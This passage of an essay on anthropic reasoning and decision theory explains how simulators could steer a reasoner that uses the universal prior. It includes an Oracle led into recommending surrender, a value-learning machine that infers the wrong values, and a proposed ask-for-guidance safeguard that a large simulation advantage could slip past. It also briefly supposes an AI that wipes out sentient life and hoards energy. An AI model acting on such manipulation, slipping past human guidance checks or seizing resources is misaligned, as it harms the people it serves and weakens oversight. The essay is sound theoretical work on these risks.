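SIA cancels the effect. It gives the larger total a thousand times as much weight, because that total contains a thousand times as many people you might have been. Learning your rank then returns the odds to what they were before you applied SIA.

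Under UDASSA, the size of the doomsday effect depends on the type of pointer used to locate an observer. Coordinates have the same length whatever happens later, so they don't penalise theories that predict a long future. An index into a list of all N humans takes log2 N bits, which is 37.5 bits for 200 billion people and 47.5 for 200 trillion. This 10-bit difference produces the full doomsday effect of a thousand to one. A rank in order of birth takes about 45 bits on either theory, so it produces no doomsday effect.

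The universal prior includes programs of all three kinds and gives the shortest ones the most weight. Suppose that coordinates are much longer than the other two pointers, which use equally long code to recognise people. For the smaller total, the shortest pointer is the 37.5-bit index. For the larger total, it is the rank, which takes 45 bits however many people come later. The smaller total therefore gains at most about 7.5 bits, or a factor of about 180, even against a future with 10^30 people. Under SSA, the factor would keep growing with the population. The index also needs extra code to count the list first, and if this code takes more than 7.5 bits, nearly all of the effect disappears.

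In another forum exchange, a commenter suggests that the test for "observers like us" may be shorter than the test for observers in general. UDASSA would then favour a small number of observers like us but imply nothing about the total, so our descendants could be numerous if they were different enough to fail the test. Someone objects that the additional observers exactly cancel the additional bits needed to choose one of them. That would be right if the additional observers shared your experiences, since each would then provide another program that prints them. But people born in the distant future don't share your experiences, so they lengthen the index without adding to your weight.

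One defender of SIA argues that every other view has to accept the doomsday argument. The rule based on order of birth seems to be an exception, because it assumes from the start that you are likely to be born early. This assumption needs some defence, because an outsider who drew one person at random from everyone who will ever live would have no reason to expect someone born early. The assumption follows from the universal prior only if the shortest pointer to you counts people in order.

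Lorec accepts a short future for a different reason. Lorec thinks most civilisations accidentally create an AI with its own goals fairly early in their history, and that the AI then eliminates all sentient life and hoards the available energy. Most sentient beings would then belong to young civilisations, so neither our early date nor our low rank would be surprising. This explanation fits the silence only if such an AI doesn't spread visibly, or if civilisations are so rare that none has arisen close enough for us to see.

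Rules that avoid the doomsday argument can still imply a short future for us, because we see no sign of other civilisations. One example is Neal's rule, which is based on the probability that somebody has your exact memories. A critic points out that, in a universe the size of the observable one, this rule favours theories on which practically every star system produces a civilisation. For the sky still to look empty, each civilisation, including ours, would need to have less than one chance in 10^12 of ever expanding beyond its own star.

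## Weighting universes by importance when making decisions

The weight of a universe can mean how likely you are to be in it, or how much your choices matter there. SSA, SIA and UDASSA all produce probabilities, and the bits that simulators gain by choosing whom to simulate make it more likely that you are in a simulation. But a decision also depends on the stakes, which may be very small in a simulation.

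Suppose that 1,000 people have exactly your experiences. One lives in an unsimulated world, and the other 999 live in separate simulations that will stop tonight. You can spend the afternoon building flood defences or take it off. In a simulation the work does no good and costs you the afternoon, which we can count as a loss of 1. In the unsimulated world it prevents damage worth 10,000. You can't tell which of the 1,000 people you are, so you should be 99.9% sure that you are in a simulation. The expected value of working is still positive:

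0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 9.

You could also leave out the probabilities. All 1,000 people reason the same way, so they will all make the same choice. If they all work, the total gain is 10,000 − 999, or 9,001. This is 1,000 times the expected value for one person, so both calculations lead to the same choice. You can be nearly certain you are in a simulation and still act as if you weren't. But if the flood would do less than 999 of damage, taking the afternoon off would be the better choice.

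Bets can therefore be a poor guide to beliefs. Suppose you think it 90% likely that simulators will write a message across the sky in an hour and then stop the simulation. A friend bets you $100 at even odds that no message will appear. You should refuse the bet even though you would probably win, because you couldn't spend the winnings, whereas you would miss the $100 if you lost.

Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* separates probability from importance in a similar way. Suppose two theories each describe a multiverse so large that somebody is certain to have your experiences. Your existence then favours neither theory. But if one implies many more copies of you, and many more people for them to help, you have a practical reason to act as if it is true. In a 2015 update, Tomasik proposes that you think of yourself as all your copies at once, and give each theory the probability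 that an outsider would give it if they ignored your existence.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai had already developed a theory along these lines in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It represents a decision maker as a program, S, that receives a string, X, recording all their memories and observations, and returns a choice, Y. A universe is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. S returns the same Y wherever it runs on the same X. The decision maker considers what would happen in all of these places if S returned each possible Y, and chooses the one with the best consequences overall, without asking which place they are in.

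McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. A policy, f, specifies an output for every possible input. Its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all possible histories E,

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if S follows f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The decision maker finds the best policy before receiving any input, and then looks up what it recommends for the input that arrives.

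Choosing the whole policy at once can matter. Suppose one copy of you sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2, and both win a prize if one says "left" and the other says "right". If we choose the output for each input separately, nothing ensures that the copies will give different answers. A policy can assign "left" to 1 and "right" to 2.

Dai illustrates the theory with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. By now paying can only lose you $100, but a policy of paying is worth

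0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

more than a policy of refusing, so UDT recommends paying. According to the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories refuse at this point, although both would have favoured agreeing before the toss. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes, while evidential decision theory also treats it as evidence about other things.

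A decision maker who never updates can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white, and you earn points for accurate predictions. The best policy is to predict red with a probability equal to the share of the remaining balls that are red. If the first ball is red, the probability for the second is 4/9, the same as with ordinary updating. Universes in which you would have seen something else keep their weight, but your answer to this input usually has no effect there, so you can ignore them.

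UDT has no step where you would apply SSA or SIA. Unlike UDASSA, it also allows universes that no program can compute. But it requires you to work out the consequences of a program's output, possibly across all of mathematics, and Dai acknowledges that nobody knows how to reason when uncertain about those consequences.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies the same general idea to the Sleeping Beauty problem. He asks how much Beauty should pay for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, given that the experimenters offer her one each time she wakes.

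On Sunday, Beauty can decide what she wants her later selves to do. Heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2. If the price is £x and she adds up the gains from every awakening, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy for less than 2/3 of a pound, or about 67p. If she instead averages the gains over her awakenings, buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

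and she should pay no more than 50p. The first price is what we would expect from someone who uses SIA and the second from someone who uses SSA, but Beauty gave tails a probability of 1/2 both times. Her two answers differ only in how she values her copies.

Selfish people can arrive at either price. Suppose that on heads the experimenters create one of two identical people, chosen at random, and on tails they create both. If you care only about one particular body, you lose nothing when heads creates the other person, and you will pay up to 67p. If you identify with whichever person exists on heads, you will pay at most 50p.

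Armstrong also compares SSA's reference class with the group of people whose welfare you average. If Beauty includes one other person in the average, the most she would pay rises from 50p to 57p. With ten others it is about 65p, and with a very large population it approaches 67p. The arbitrary choice of a reference class then becomes a choice about whose welfare to care about, which people may find easier to defend.

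These calculations count the copies once. Beauty can take account of her copies through her probabilities or through the consequences of a shared decision, but not both. Suppose she uses SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3, and also doubles the gain on tails because she will buy twice. She will pay up to 80p per coupon, but at 75p the coupons lose her an average of 12.5p per experiment.

The same method works for universes A and B, where A has twelve times the prior weight and B has a thousand people with your experiences. Suppose that each of these people can buy a ticket that pays £1 in B. If you add up everybody's gains, you should buy for less than

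1000/1012 = 98.8p.

If you average them within each universe, you should pay less than 1/13 of a pound (7.7p). These prices correspond to SIA's odds of 83 to 1 for B and SSA's odds of 12 to 1 for A, but the probabilities of the universes are the same in both cases.

Weighting universes by importance makes the Presumptuous Philosopher less presumptuous. A philosopher who adds up everyone's gains may accept a bet on the larger universe at extreme odds, because many more philosophers would win it there. The philosopher can still think both theories equally likely and want the physicists to run their experiment. As Armstrong points out, this reason for accepting extreme odds disappears if each universe contains only one such philosopher, however many other people it contains.

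People don't have to be identical to make decisions together in this way. Armstrong uses "linking" to mean a restriction on what two people might jointly decide, and calls a linking self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For two identical people, the linking that they will choose alike is self-confirming, but the linking that they will choose differently is not, because they will choose alike even if they both believe it. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using non-anthropic probabilities. This could cover simulated copies whose circumstances differ slightly from yours, although the theory doesn't settle how to share the gains, which people who differ may disagree about.

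### What happens to the simulators' advantage

Under UDASSA, simulators who reproduce only selected observers gain A bits of weight for those observers' experiences. Policy-based theories don't compare explanations of your experiences, so they have no step that adds this weight. The reconstruction below shows what replaces that step for someone who weights universes by description length.

Our universe has a weight of 2^(−H), and the simulators' universe has a weight of 2^(−S). Let V_d be the difference your choice makes in our universe, and V_s the difference it makes in the simulators' universe, added up over every copy of you there. Our universe then matters more to your decision if

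2^(−H) × V_d > 2^(−S) × V_s, or log2(V_d/V_s) > H − S.

The formula contains no location cost, output rule or anthropic update. If the two universes have equally long descriptions, the one where your choice makes more difference determines what you should do, even if a simulation is a much more probable explanation of your experiences. If your choice makes a million times as much difference in our universe, the description of the simulators' universe has to be at least 20 bits shorter for that universe to matter as much.

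Simulators can respond by raising V_s, for example by running more copies of you or by rewarding your copies with resources in their own universe. If what they promise has no limit, it would outweigh any finite difference in description length, just as an unlimited number of observers did under SIA. Armstrong claims that anthropic decision theory works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded. This seems right, but someone who adds up welfare without a limit still gets an infinite sum.

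### Experiences and values

In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano says that simulators may dominate the explanation of his experiences without dominating what he considers morally valuable. He therefore thinks evaluating policies by their consequences should be safe if two conditions hold.

One view is that you already have a utility function and use the universal prior only as a tool to find out how your decision is connected to what you value. The utility function may still weight universes by something like the universal prior, but your own experiences then have no special place in it.

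The other condition is that you don't use the same sort of induction to learn what you value. Suppose a machine tries to learn a person's values from their behaviour. If its best explanation of its observations is a simulation, it may infer that the person is an imitation whose real aims are those of the simulators. Weighing the stakes doesn't correct this mistake, because the machine measures the stakes by the values it has learned.

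In a separate exchange, a commenter suggests that the machine could ignore the possibility of a simulation while it learns. Machines in simulations would then learn the wrong values, but the unsimulated machine would learn the right ones. This requires defining which hypotheses count as simulations, and nobody has found a precise definition. Christiano's distinction therefore works best for people who already know what they care about.

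### Bridge rules and physicalism

Kosoy traces the simulators' advantage to the bridge rule, or readout, that connects a world to one agent's observations, a step that comes before the decision. Two people who reason with such rules can disagree even if they know the same facts about a world. The being in her story of the seven wizards concludes that it is in a simulation, but a milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to think so. Kosoy suspects that reasoners without bridge rules would converge on the same beliefs, although she hasn't proved it.

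Her remedy is the physicalist theory she developed with Appel, which needs no bridge rule. Its hypotheses are about physical states and computations together, and what counts as a physical state can vary from one hypothesis to another. Kosoy describes the theory as a precise form of UDT, because it evaluates whole policies and doesn't assign probabilities to what an agent will see next.

A simulation hypothesis must then explain the laws of physics better than those laws explain themselves. We can put this roughly in bits. If the simulators' universe takes S bits, and specifying which laws they chose to simulate takes another k, the hypothesis is shorter than our physics only if

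S + k < H.

Kosoy accepts that this could happen. The value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has no known explanation. If a study of possible civilisations showed that simulators prefer that exact value, k would be smaller and a physicalist could reasonably take the simulation seriously.

Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but doubts that this solves the problem. Simulators also gain an advantage by concentrating on decisions that would give them influence, and he thinks only an approach based on consequences can remove it. While that advantage remains, Kosoy's precaution of acting only when every reasonably probable hypothesis approves may still fail.

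Kosoy's question about what simulators would still explain seems a good one, and Christiano doesn't give an example in terms of the laws of physics. But their disagreement also concerns what sort of preferences a physicalist can have. Kosoy later judged that the strongest objection to her and Appel's theory is that its monotonicity principle appears to conflict with human preferences. Under this principle, running an additional computation can never make things worse, so the agent can't regard any experience as worse than none, whereas most people would say that torture is. Kosoy writes that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange, though the theory remains her best guess.

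### The argument without the universal prior

A reasoner can be vulnerable to simulators without using the universal prior. It only has to conclude that it is probably in a simulation.

Suppose people build an Oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what they will observe. When a neighbouring civilisation demands territory, the people ask the Oracle whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they fight or if they concede. In the unsimulated world, the president would have a 90% chance of being satisfied after fighting and a 20% chance after conceding. But simulators who favour the neighbours have run 999 simulations of the Oracle at this moment, each of which takes little compute. In these simulations, they make sure that the Oracle later sees a satisfied president if it recommends conceding and a dissatisfied one if it recommends fighting.

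The Oracle can't tell which of the 1,000 cases it is in. The probability that it will observe a satisfied president is therefore

- 0.001 × 90% = 0.09% if they fight;
- 99.9% + 0.001 × 20% = 99.92% if they concede.

The Oracle reports these figures, and the people give up their territory. The simulators have influenced a decision by unsimulated people without any contact with them, even though the Oracle calculated correctly.

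The people should have asked about value instead. Suppose a good outcome matters a million times as much in the unsimulated world as in one short simulation. Fighting is then worth 900,000, and conceding is worth 200,000 plus 999 from the simulators' rewards. Those rewards are too small to change the decision, so they should fight.

Using the Oracle's probabilities at all is also a problem, because a simulation that uses little compute may include the Oracle and little else. A farmer about to lose his land has much less reason to think he is in such a simulation, because its designers had no need to include his thoughts. His evidence about where he is therefore differs from the Oracle's, even though both know the same history.

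This version avoids the objection, from *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, that simulators can't compute the universal prior. It also doesn't require a very simple universe with intelligent life, since the simulators could live in a universe like ours. However, it requires them to run many simulations of the right moment. In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many Oracles both inside and outside simulations, so counting them wouldn't give a probability. The Oracle would then need some way to weight places in the universe, and the universal prior is one option. The argument doesn't need that particular prior, but it needs a weighting under which most Oracles are in simulations.

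Christiano doubts that the problem will matter much in practice. He thinks a reasoner is using its resources badly if its best hypothesis contains minds far more capable than its own. Kosoy replies that it can reason about such minds without running them, so it needn't waste resources. Christiano accepts that this is less bad, but still expects a good reasoner to learn directly what those minds know about the world instead of working out what they would conclude.

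### Refusing to be influenced

One response is to stop using the universal prior for important decisions. Xu suggests that our reasoning is evidence of how people in other universes will reason. If everybody recognises the danger and refuses to rely on the prior, simulators have no decisions to influence and no reason to spend resources trying.

But refusal works only if nearly everyone refuses. Xu gives the example of a universe with so much computing power that people could base decisions on a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discovered it. Simulators might continue for the sake of such people, and their records could still match the observations of others. Refusal also doesn't protect people from the Oracle's mistake, which it can make without the universal prior.

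You could instead adopt a policy of ignoring rewards that simulators offer only to influence you. If they can predict this policy, they have no reason to offer the rewards. This is a sensible answer to the Oracle problem, where the simulators gain a whole territory by running a few simulations that take little compute. Refusing is less clearly right when they offer something you value more than what you give up, since that would be an ordinary trade.

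For most actions, the simulators' possible aims may cancel out, because a reasoner that knows nothing about those aims has to treat them as equally likely to oppose an action or favour it. Some people dismiss the whole subject for this reason. But the aims don't cancel out for an action that might appeal to simulators of every kind, such as handing power to a machine that works out what possible simulators want and serves all of them in proportion.

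A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests building a machine that avoids this sort of reasoning and stops to ask for guidance when its motives conflict. Kosoy replies that if every slight conflict counts, the machine will always be stopping. If it ignores conflicts below some threshold, a simulation hypothesis with an astronomical advantage will push the alternative below that threshold, so the machine wouldn't stop to ask. The suggestion probably wouldn't work alone, but it might work in combination with her physicalism, which aims to remove that advantage.

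### Randomising the prior

If people chose their universal machine from precise historical details, as Xu suggests, simulators might not be able to predict it. He estimates that they would then lose 20 to 30 of the 30 to 40 bits they gain from selection.

The proposal assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in a universe with enough computing power. It also assumes that simulators can't coordinate. Suppose each of a million possible machines gives a short program to a different civilisation. Whichever machine you choose, one of the civilisations has an advantage. If the civilisations have agreed to pursue their aims jointly, it doesn't matter to them which one has it.

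Even if both assumptions hold, simulators keep whatever they gain by skipping empty space and avoiding the readout, so randomising is at best a partial defence. Randomising doesn't help the Oracle at all, because the number of simulations is the same whichever machine anyone chooses.

A related proposal is to base your decisions on chaotic events, such as which side of your face a falling leaf touches, so that simulators would have to model the weather of the whole planet. But they could choose the side at random instead. Nobody inside the simulation could tell the difference, and the simulators would still learn how you respond to each result.

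### Doing without a prior

Anybody who abandons the universal prior because it seems easy to influence still needs some way to weight hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and Kosoy thinks any powerful reasoner must prefer simple explanations. Another prior might give simulators less weight, but it would need its own defence against them. UDT has the same problem because it still requires a weight for every universe.

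Dai notes that if your preferences about one universe don't depend on what happens in another, a set of weights and a utility function can represent them. The weights could express how much you care about each universe. In a discussion of the Oracle argument, one participant thinks there may be an objective measure of how real each universe is. Another thinks choosing the weights is more like choosing ethical principles, and that mathematics makes some choices more attractive without settling the matter. If the second participant is right, you could give the simulators' universe little weight without making a factual mistake, but somebody who preferred universe B to universe A wouldn't be making one either.
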